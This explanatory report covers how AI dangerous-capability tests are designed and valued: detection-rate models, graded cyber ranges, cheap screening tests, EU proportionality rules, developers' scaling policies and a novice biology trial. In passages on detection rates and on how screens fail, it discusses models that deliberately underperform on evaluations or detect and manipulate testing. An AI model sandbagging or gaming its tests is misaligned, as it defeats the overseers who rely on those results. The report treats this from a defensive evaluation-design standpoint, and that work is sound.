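One mathematical model of AI testing puts danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples, and arranges the tests along it by severity. An AI model whose true level is Y can pass only tests at or below Y, and it may fail some of those, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. The testers estimate its danger as the highest level at which it passes a test. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the mathematical model has no false alarms.

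A detection rate, r(y), describes the quality of the tests at each level y. For a very short stretch of the scale below Y, the chance that the tests in that stretch reveal the capability is r(y) times the length of the stretch. The rate is higher where testers have built more and better tests.

The estimate is at or below some level y only if every stretch between y and Y fails to reveal anything. Multiplying together the chances of failure for all those short stretches gives an exponential:

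F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to Y

F(y) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than y, so the chance of missing a crossing is F evaluated at the capability threshold. If the detection rate r is constant and the model is a distance d past the threshold, that chance is exp(−r × d). Doubling the detection rate therefore reduces the chance of a miss as much as doubling the model's distance past the threshold.

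Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Their results are consistent with rates of 2 and 0.5. They set the threshold at danger level 5 and have danger rise by one level per time step until it reaches 10. The lag in the table is the average time between when danger crosses the threshold and when the tests detect it, counting only crossings the tests eventually detect.

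| Coverage | Better tests (rate 2) | Weaker tests (rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage from 0 to 10 | Lag 0.5 steps, almost no chance of a miss | Lag 1.5 steps, miss chance just under 0.1 |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Lag just under 0.5, miss chance about 0.1 | Lag 1.27, miss chance 0.4 |
| As above, but with the threshold beyond the point where the rate falls | Lag about 1, miss chance over 0.8 | Lag about 1, miss chance over 0.8 |

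The formula explains most of these figures. With even coverage, the weaker tests have five levels to detect the crossing, so the chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 0.08. If coverage thins out at level 6, they have one level at a rate of 0.5 and four at 0.1, so the chance of a miss is exp(−0.9), or 0.41. If the threshold were at 8, good tests at lower levels wouldn't help, because both sets would have only two thinly covered levels left to detect the crossing, and the chance of a miss would be exp(−0.2), or 0.82.

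When coverage gets worse, the weaker tests' average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27. This looks like an improvement only because the average leaves out missed crossings, many of which would have counted as long delays under better coverage. Anyone who judged a testing programme only by how quickly it found the dangers it detected would make the same mistake.

These results suggest that a developer should keep testing some way past the threshold, not only at it as the decision theory might imply. The better tests have an 86 per cent chance of flagging a model one level over the threshold, and the weaker ones have a 39 per cent chance. These percentages are the "share flagged" in the earlier formula for the value of a test at the action threshold. With no false alarms, the better tests would be worth 7.8 and the weaker ones 3.5. Models further over the threshold are easier to catch, so the models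 that are hardest to classify are often those whose classification would matter most.

Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them. They looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it would be difficult to work out real detection rates from them. Actual tests produce false alarms, and one scale can't describe a model that is good at hacking and poor at biology. The exponential also assumes that failing the harder tests is no evidence about whether a model will fail the easier ones. If a model deliberately underperforms, or testers give it poor tools throughout, it may fail all the tests. The chance of a miss would then be much higher than the formula gives, however many tests there were.

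### Tests for a line and tests for a trend

Concentrating tests on one threshold loses the signal across scales that Ngo asks for. If only a model past the threshold can pass any of the tests, earlier models all score zero, and those scores don't show how quickly the models were improving, if at all.

Bova and colleagues give two reasons to worry about tests aimed only at the threshold. First, the threshold may be too high, especially if several moderate capabilities are more harmful together than separately, and these tests would not reveal the harm building up below it. Second, people need time to prepare research and policy before a model crosses the threshold. Repeated scores of zero may even encourage a government to cut spending on tests because the danger seems distant.

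When testers look only just ahead of current models, they use each estimate of danger to guess where the next model will be, and these estimates tend to be a little low. If their guesses are too narrow, the errors accumulate and the tests fall further behind. One proposal is to divide a fixed budget between tests close to the best current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

Graded tests, which give credit for partial success, are a good way both to see models approaching a threshold and to check, with the upper part of the scale, whether one has crossed it. One can also calculate how much the information about the trend is worth to a decision. Suppose a developer thinks its next model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, too low for the example's test to be useful. Graded results on the current model then show much faster progress than expected, and the developer raises the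 figure to 8 per cent. The test is now worth 4.6 when the next model arrives. The graded results were useful even though the current model was plainly safe, because they changed which model the developer would test next.

For the same reason, Bova and colleagues think new information is extremely valuable when a test suggests that progress has suddenly accelerated. The acceleration makes old forecasts less reliable, so more models may be near a threshold.

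A good record can also create false confidence, because a testing programme can look most accurate shortly before it fails. In one of the paper's simulations, AI developers pay for many tests at first but spend less as competition increases. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the error shrinks. Then models become too capable for those tests to measure, and the error grows abruptly just past the threshold.

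A graded test made up of separate laboratory trials with volunteers would be far too expensive for most organisations. Scoring the stages within one long task is cheaper, but designers then have to decide what counts as a stage.

### Partial progress on a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this with simulated computer attacks. Its exercise "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model can attack safely. A full attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Testers count how many steps a model completes, so an incomplete attack still gets a score.

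AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, shows that partial progress came before completion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

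A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that couldn't complete the first step. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 could get halfway, which was a good reason to test its successors carefully. AISI treated finishing as a milestone that didn't commit anyone to act, but a developer could use the same scale for an if-then commitment.

The averages may make progress look smoother than it was. If three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6. The model seems to have either stopped around the middle or finished. Steps differ in difficulty, and a model that gets past one hard step may complete many easier ones quickly, so a score of 16 out of 32 doesn't mean that half the work remains.

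A test with a chain of steps can also hide abilities that only the later steps measure. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The later version finished this range in 3 of 10 attempts.

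Scores also depend on how much work testers let a model do. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. The testers' estimate was therefore a lower bound on its ability, as in Bova and colleagues' model.

Even a graded scale becomes less useful once models can do its hardest tasks. AISI also has a collection of shorter hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task can be, in human working time, before models become unreliable. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends and succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the tasks could no longer separate the best models from one another. AISI had to keep a low limit on tokens, because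 without it the models did too well to measure.

AISI therefore built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. It took five months to build, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it.

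The success rate went from zero to 100 per cent between one model and its successors, so anyone tracking only completions would have had no warning. An attack on a real company could be harder, because the models ran without their usual safeguards and no human defenders tried to stop them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

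AISI's experts were among the people best placed to judge, and they had thought the range was well beyond that year's models. If they had been certain, they would have had no reason to run it on the Astra models. But in the worked example, even a 5 per cent chance of being wrong is enough to justify testing.

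## How can cheap tests decide which models get expensive ones?

Most testers cannot give a full test to every model that might be near a threshold. They can start with a screening test, a cheap test used to decide which models get a more expensive one.

An easy test makes a good screen because failing it is more informative than passing it. Suppose testers show a model a short piece of code, tell it which lines contain a flaw, and ask it to exploit the flaw. If the model fails, it is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws in a large program, so the testers can stop. If it succeeds, that only justifies a harder test, because the model had help that a real attacker would lack.

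Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes a screen of this kind. One of its capability thresholds is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Before testing for that ability, Anthropic would check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Failing this check would be enough to show that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic would begin testing for the threshold itself by the time a model could do these tasks.

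### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose an institute has 20 models to assess and 3 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows which. A full test is always correct but costs 20, so fully testing every model costs 400. A screen costs 1 and flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 25 per cent of safe ones.

Screening all 20 models costs 20. On average the screen flags 2.85 of the 3 dangerous models and 4.25 of the 17 safe ones, so 7.1 models go on to the full test, which costs another 142. The total falls from 400 to 162, but an average of 0.15 dangerous models slip through. To see whether the saving justifies the misses, we can calculate a break-even point:

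break-even cost of a miss = (full tests avoided − cost of screening) / dangerous models missed

Here the break-even cost of missing a dangerous model is (258 − 20) / 0.15, or about 1,590, the price of about 80 full tests. Screening is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than that. If the full test were the $1.9 million laboratory trial with novices, the break-even cost would be about $150 million. A pandemic would cost far more, so an institute that could afford to run the trial on every model should do so instead of relying on this screen.

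Few institutes could afford to run the full test on every model. A budget of 160 buys eight full tests, and eight models chosen at random would include only 1.2 of the 3 dangerous ones on average. For almost the same amount, the screen and its follow-up tests would find 2.85 on average. Screening can therefore be the best use of a small budget even when a miss would be catastrophic, and the break-even figure shows when to ask for a larger budget.

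The next table varies the quality of the screen and keeps the costs the same.

| Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Total cost | Dangerous models missed | Screening pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 162 | 0.15 | 1,590 |
| 99% | 25% | 164 | 0.03 | 7,850 |
| 80% | 25% | 153 | 0.60 | 410 |
| 95% | 50% | 247 | 0.15 | 1,020 |
| 100% | 100% | 420 | 0 | Never pays |

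Doubling the false alarms lowers the break-even point by about a third, while letting the catch rate fall from 95 to 80 per cent lowers it by about three-quarters. Designers should therefore set the pass mark low and accept many false alarms. But at these prices, a screen must clear more than one in 20 models to pay for itself.

After the screen, a flagged model has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous and a cleared model has a 1.2 per cent chance. With the costs and test from the earlier worked example, flagged models would fall inside the testing range and cleared models would fall below it.

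The full test will also make mistakes, which slightly strengthens the case for screening. If it catches only 90 per cent of dangerous models, it would have missed some of those that the screen wrongly cleared. The break-even point then rises to about 1,760, assuming the two tests' mistakes are independent.

### How heavy a test may a regulator require?

Unlike the institute in the example, which pays for its own tests, a regulator makes somebody else pay, and European Union law limits how much it can require. Under the principle of proportionality, an EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which came out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, applies these three conditions to AI tests.

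A suitable test gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk it is meant to assess. The article proposes four criteria. The test should be realistic, which for hacking means including messy inputs and incomplete information. It should be sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It should be specific to the risk, measuring skills an attacker would need. Finally, it should be rigorous by the standards of measurement science.

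A test is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and its intrusiveness, such as whether testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt a service. The necessary tests form a Pareto frontier, along which getting more information always means accepting more burden. This frontier is difficult to find because one test may reveal more about an attacker's planning and another more about their technical skill. Where the difference between two tests is negligible, the article would let the regulator require only the less burdensome one.

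The regulator chooses a point on the frontier by weighing the burden against the latest estimate of the model's risk, confidence in that estimate, and the size of the company. If nobody has estimated the risk yet, early signs such as the training data or the expected number of users can help.

For these reasons, the article recommends testing in tiers. Testers start with a cheap test, such as multiple-choice questions, and stop if the model clearly fails. They move to more demanding tests if the result is inconclusive, the model scores near the maximum, or the risk looks higher than expected. The article also treats the precautionary principle in EU law as a strong reason to continue until testers are confident enough in their estimate.

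The article's case study concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing sets of tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws, with the relevant code pointed out | Low: self-contained, with a simple loop of attempts | Failure is informative, success is a weak sign of risk |
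| BountyBench | Work through a wider range of attack tasks, in conditions closer to a security expert's | Higher: several systems to set up and run together | Shows how far a model gets and how it fails |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from start to finish, across many varied cases | Apparently the highest | Gives the firmest statistical evidence |

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym could all be suitable, although none covers other attacks such as breaking encryption. All three can also be necessary, because each provides a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk.

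The article gives no measured costs or catch rates, so nobody could use it to fill in the table of 20 models. Its ranking is based on how the tests are designed, and Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the article, also helped create HonestCyberEval. By the article's own account, researchers still have to work out how to compare tests. It recommends that test developers document both the information a test provides and the burden it imposes.

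The article's standard is also looser than decision relevance. It uses "informational value" to mean what a test reveals about a risk, so a test could be suitable and necessary without changing what anybody does. The balancing step could exclude such a test, but only if the regulator asks what the information would be used for.

### Testing tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU already has tiers of this kind in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

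Developers who sign the Code agree to assess risks continuously, partly by "conducting lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3". Appendix 3 sets the standards of rigour for full evaluations, and the Code gives automated tests as an example of the lighter evaluations. Developers run the lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, and affordances are the tools and permissions it has. Each developer must describe and justify its trigger points, but the Code sets no numerical thresholds for them.

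Depending on light test results, incidents and monitoring after release, the developer responds by "increasing the breadth and/or depth of assessment" or by starting a full risk assessment. In a full assessment, it identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. The developer must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the market, even if the light test results are good. At other times, the light tests help the developer decide whether a model needs closer attention.

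Developers can save effort by reusing earlier work. The Code's recital on proportionality says they "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the systemic risks". It also lets them use information about similar models when they list the risks of a new one.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on the wiki at krisyotam.com, a developer can also do without independent evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a cheap comparison can replace an expensive test. The comparison would be unreliable if both models scored near the maximum, because the new one could be much more capable without scoring any higher.

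### When developers test again

Anthropic once published numerical triggers for testing. Its 2023 policy, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods, so a fourfold increase means that performance has improved as much as it would have from training the old model with four times the computation.

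In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that one round of tests had finished three days late because teams were working on getting better performance out of the model, and it wanted to avoid rushing that work in future. It also found that the shorter schedule led teams to test often at the expense of improving their methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts six months as reasonable at the time, but warns that the interval would be uncomfortably long once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

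Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied the rule in two stages. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if automated tests in risky domains showed a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. If neither condition was met, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", though the official in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment.

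Small improvements added up under this rule because each new model was compared with the last one fully assessed, which might not be the last one released. If each model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third model after the baseline would have 3.4 times the baseline's compute and need no full assessment, while the fourth would have 5.1 times and need one.

This trigger is weak because it measures how much a model has changed rather than how close it is to danger. It could require an expensive test of a model far below any threshold, yet let one just below a threshold improve almost fourfold without another full test. The 2023 policy tried to cover such growth with a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from a threshold. Anthropic later admitted that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its methods.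 Version 2.2 instead let the official limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold.

Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the numerical trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model, and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage by the model or of automated research. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis after judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of either kind. It expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition.

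These are deadlines for publishing analysis. The reports must include test results, but no formula determines which model gets which test. Anthropic can now avoid a full round of tests from which it would learn nothing, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether it skipped a test that mattered. Anyone could check whether six months had passed, but the company has to judge whether a model is "significantly more capable".

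Other developers have divided the work in similar ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 starts with "scalable evaluations", automated tests with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model reaches that score, "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies, provide further evidence. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a schedule for early-warning tests, with tests planned for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These tests were meant to raise an alert before a model reached a dangerous level.

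### How screens fail

The case for the screen in the 20-model example depends heavily on its 95 per cent catch rate, which nobody could confirm from experience. On average, the screen misses one dangerous model for every 133 models it screens. Even if the institute fully tested every model the screen cleared, it would have to test more than a hundred, on average, to find one miss.

The catch rate may also be lower than it looks because testers put little effort into the screen. Getting a model to show its full ability, which testers call elicitation, can take careful prompting, suitable tools and extra training. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be low, which is plausible for models so far below a threshold that better prompting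 would not have closed the gap. The same judgment would be much less reassuring for a model close to the threshold.

Version 2.2 set demanding rules for elicitation in a comprehensive assessment. Testers had to use models without safety training that might hide their abilities, and consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning and expert prompting. The policy set no such rules for the preliminary assessment, although a model that showed too little capability there would get no other test. The EU Code also exempts light tests from its standards of rigour, but every model still gets a full assessment before release.

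Better elicitation can justify a much more expensive screen. In the 20-model example, suppose that a miss costs 400 and careless prompting has reduced the catch rate to 80 per cent. Restoring it to 95 per cent would prevent 0.45 misses, worth 180, and add 9 to the cost of full tests. The institute could therefore increase what it pays for the screen from 1 to as much as 9.5 per model without being worse off.

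Screening is harder when a model deliberately performs below its ability, because failing an easy test is informative only if the model tried to pass. Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model fails the screen on purpose, testers may never run the longer test that could have shown them something odd. Testers can compare the model's screening results with its performance on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that writes excellent software but can't exploit a simple flaw in code it has just been shown should get the full test anyway. Running the full test after a set amount of time or training computation also helps, since the model can't avoid it by giving wrong answers, though it could still underperform on the full test.

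A screen can also fail because every new model passes it. It then sends every model to the full test, as in the last row of the table, and saves nothing. This has largely happened with quick biology tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company's models now pass most of them. Testers can switch to a harder screen, but failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. If they can't find a screen hard enough that some models fail it and easy enough that failing is reassuring, they should go straight to the full test.

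### Letting each result choose the next trial

Testers can also use early results within a single test to decide how to allocate the remaining trials. AI agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers have to repeat each scenario. Repeating every scenario the same number of times wastes trials on those the agent always handles well. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) studies a method that chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones.

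The data came from 824 trials of 70 airline customer-service scenarios, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the agent and another played the customer. The agent failed a trial if its actions or the final state of the booking system did not match the correct answer. Each scenario had a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action.

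The method, called Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before every trial, it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. It then updates that scenario's distribution with the result. Because the draws are random, a scenario whose failure rate is still very uncertain after few trials still sometimes gets run.

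Suppose the agent has failed one of three trials of an irreversible action and all three trials of a simple lookup. The basic version of the method starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so its average estimates are now 40 per cent for the irreversible action and 80 per cent for the lookup. Multiplying by impact gives 2.0 and 0.8, so the irreversible action will usually get the next trial. A more elaborate version also uses features of the scenarios, such as whether they involve a payment, to predict failure rates for scenarios it has not yet tried.

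Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed the recorded trials 30 times under each method. They compared each method with an "oracle" that knew every outcome in advance and chose the trials with the most serious failures. Each percentage below is the share of the oracle's impact-weighted total that a method found with the same number of trials.

| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
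| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Usually choose the highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Usually choose the highest failure rate times impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, or 6 per cent of the recordings, the Thompson sampling method found about a fifth of all the impact-weighted failures in the recordings, which was 86 per cent of what the oracle found with the same number of trials. It used 2.8 per cent of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34 per cent under equal allocation. A much simpler rule, multiplying the observed failure rate by impact, did nearly as well, so a tester who can run only a few trials could get most of the benefit without Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling method had a clearer advantage at 300 trials.

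The scoring favours concentrating on a few scenarios, because the tenth failure in one scenario counts as much as the first failure in another. That makes sense for counting serious failures, but a developer deciding whether to release a model might learn more from ten different failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures may not mean finding more varied ones. They tested the method in only one setting, and it would test a dangerous scenario too little if a tester gave that scenario too low an impact score.

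They also warn against treating a scenario as safe because it showed no failures in a few trials. They would describe it "only as unexamined by this allocation policy at this budget". The basic method's arithmetic supports this warning, since its average estimate of the failure rate is still 25 per cent after two trials without a failure.

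## What is a test worth when it cannot settle whether a threshold has been crossed?

In the worked example, every test comes back positive or negative and the developer acts on the result. But testers of advanced models often still don't know after testing whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4.

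### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop more sophisticated attackers, though not governments. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached this threshold, and for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

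Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on some of the harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to put the safeguards on its next most advanced model even if nobody had established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to need practice in improving them.

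Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but had not found that it did. The company turned the safeguards on, kept testing, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

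The same round of tests gave results clear enough for Anthropic to conclude that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not come near the ASL-3 threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still did not know whether its models had crossed the threshold. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests can no longer show that risk is low but do not show that it is high. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that they were harmless. It could not argue that they were dangerous either, because a model can pass a quiz without being much help to a novice in a laboratory.

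Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on its new policy, expects developers to spend a long time unable to show that risk is low before they can convince many other people that it is high. He calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risks, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

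The zone can be seen as the space between two thresholds for action. A cautious developer might add safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 10 per cent, while a government might want 80 per cent before it restricts a whole industry. If the best estimate is 50 per cent, the developer will already have added safeguards, but the government won't yet impose restrictions.

### The trial with 153 novices

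Anthropic tried to resolve the uncertainty about the threshold by supporting the eight-week laboratory trial with novices described earlier. Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

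The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

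Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 50 per cent, where "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds. It runs a trial that would wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models, and looks only at whether the difference is statistically significant. If it is not, the chance of danger falls to 40 per cent, or to 22 per cent if "dangerous" means tripling the odds. Both figures are above the worked example's action threshold of 10 per cent, so neither would justify removing the safeguards.

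The rest of the data is more informative. People with language models did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55) and succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of this group completed the step. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

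A bigger trial would have narrowed the range, but even if everyone knew that the true figure was exactly 1.4, they could still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold has no number attached to "significantly assist", and Hong and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how much help for novices is meaningful.

The result could also overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the group with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A practised user might get more help. For such reasons, the researchers caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

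### When the result arrives after the next model

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through, and participants could use it from then on. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, by which time OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic gives this delay as a main reason why the evidence remains ambiguous, since more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, describes its result as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

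The delay can reduce a test's value, even to nothing. Suppose a developer has strong safeguards on, which cost 10, and thinks its old model is 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. If it had no newer model, a perfect test would be worth 5, because half the time the developer could remove the safeguards and save 10. Now suppose it has replaced the old model, and even if the old one was safe, there is a 2 per cent chance that the new one is dangerous. A perfect test of the old model is then worth 4. If that chance is 10 per cent, the test is worth nothing, because even when it shows that the old model was safe, the new one is exactly at the action threshold.

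Evidence that a model is dangerous goes out of date more slowly than evidence that it is safe. If a trial showed that an old model gives novices dangerous help, the finding would almost certainly apply to its more capable successors too. It would come too late to change the decision of a developer that already has safeguards in place, but a government or a rival company without safeguards could still use it.

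Findings about the tests themselves can also stay useful after the models are replaced. The models in this trial belonged to a generation that outscored experts on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This is decent evidence that quiz scores exaggerate what a novice can do in the lab with a model's help. Testers should be more careful about the next model's quiz scores too, at least until people get better at using language models or developers build better interfaces. Active Site hopes the trial will serve as a baseline, and repeating the same tasks with newer models would show whether the gap between quiz scores and novices' lab performance is closing.

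### What precaution does to a test's value

With the worked example's loss of 100 and safeguard cost of 10, a developer whose quick tests left it at p = 0.5 would have switched the strong safeguards on. Another capability test could then improve that decision only by showing that the developer can safely switch them off.

The standard test, which flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of safe ones, isn't good enough to change the developer's decision. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 are dangerous, and the test clears 50 of them, along with 400 of the 500 safe ones. A model that the test clears therefore has a 50 in 450, or 11 per cent, chance of being dangerous. That is still just above the action threshold, so the developer keeps the safeguards on after either result and the test is worth nothing.

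A test that catches 98 per cent of dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, misses only 10 of them. The chance that a model which tests negative is dangerous falls to 2.4 per cent, so the developer can switch the safeguards off for 410 of the 1,000 models. That saves 4,100 and loses 1,000 to missed dangers, a net gain of 3.1 per model.

Reducing false alarms adds much less value. A test that never flagged a safe model but still missed one dangerous model in ten would be worth only 0.5. At the original false-alarm rate, a test has to catch more than 91 per cent of dangerous models to have any value. For models that are probably safe, reducing false alarms mattered more than catching more dangerous models. A developer that has already taken precautions therefore needs a different kind of test from a developer that is still deciding, and a trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting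 a doubled risk is a poor candidate.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI has made the same kind of choice several times. Its Preparedness Framework has a capability threshold called High, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as High without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold.

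The evidence was mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It failed the same hard questions as o3 on a set of virology problems. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They also found errors that could set back a moderately experienced person by months.

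OpenAI's reasoning depended on the trend as well as these results. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of High. Each improvement looked minor by itself, but the company thought that enough of them could push a model over the threshold. This is sensible, because a tester who only asks whether the latest model is much more dangerous than the last one may never find the model that crossed. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the early classification as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

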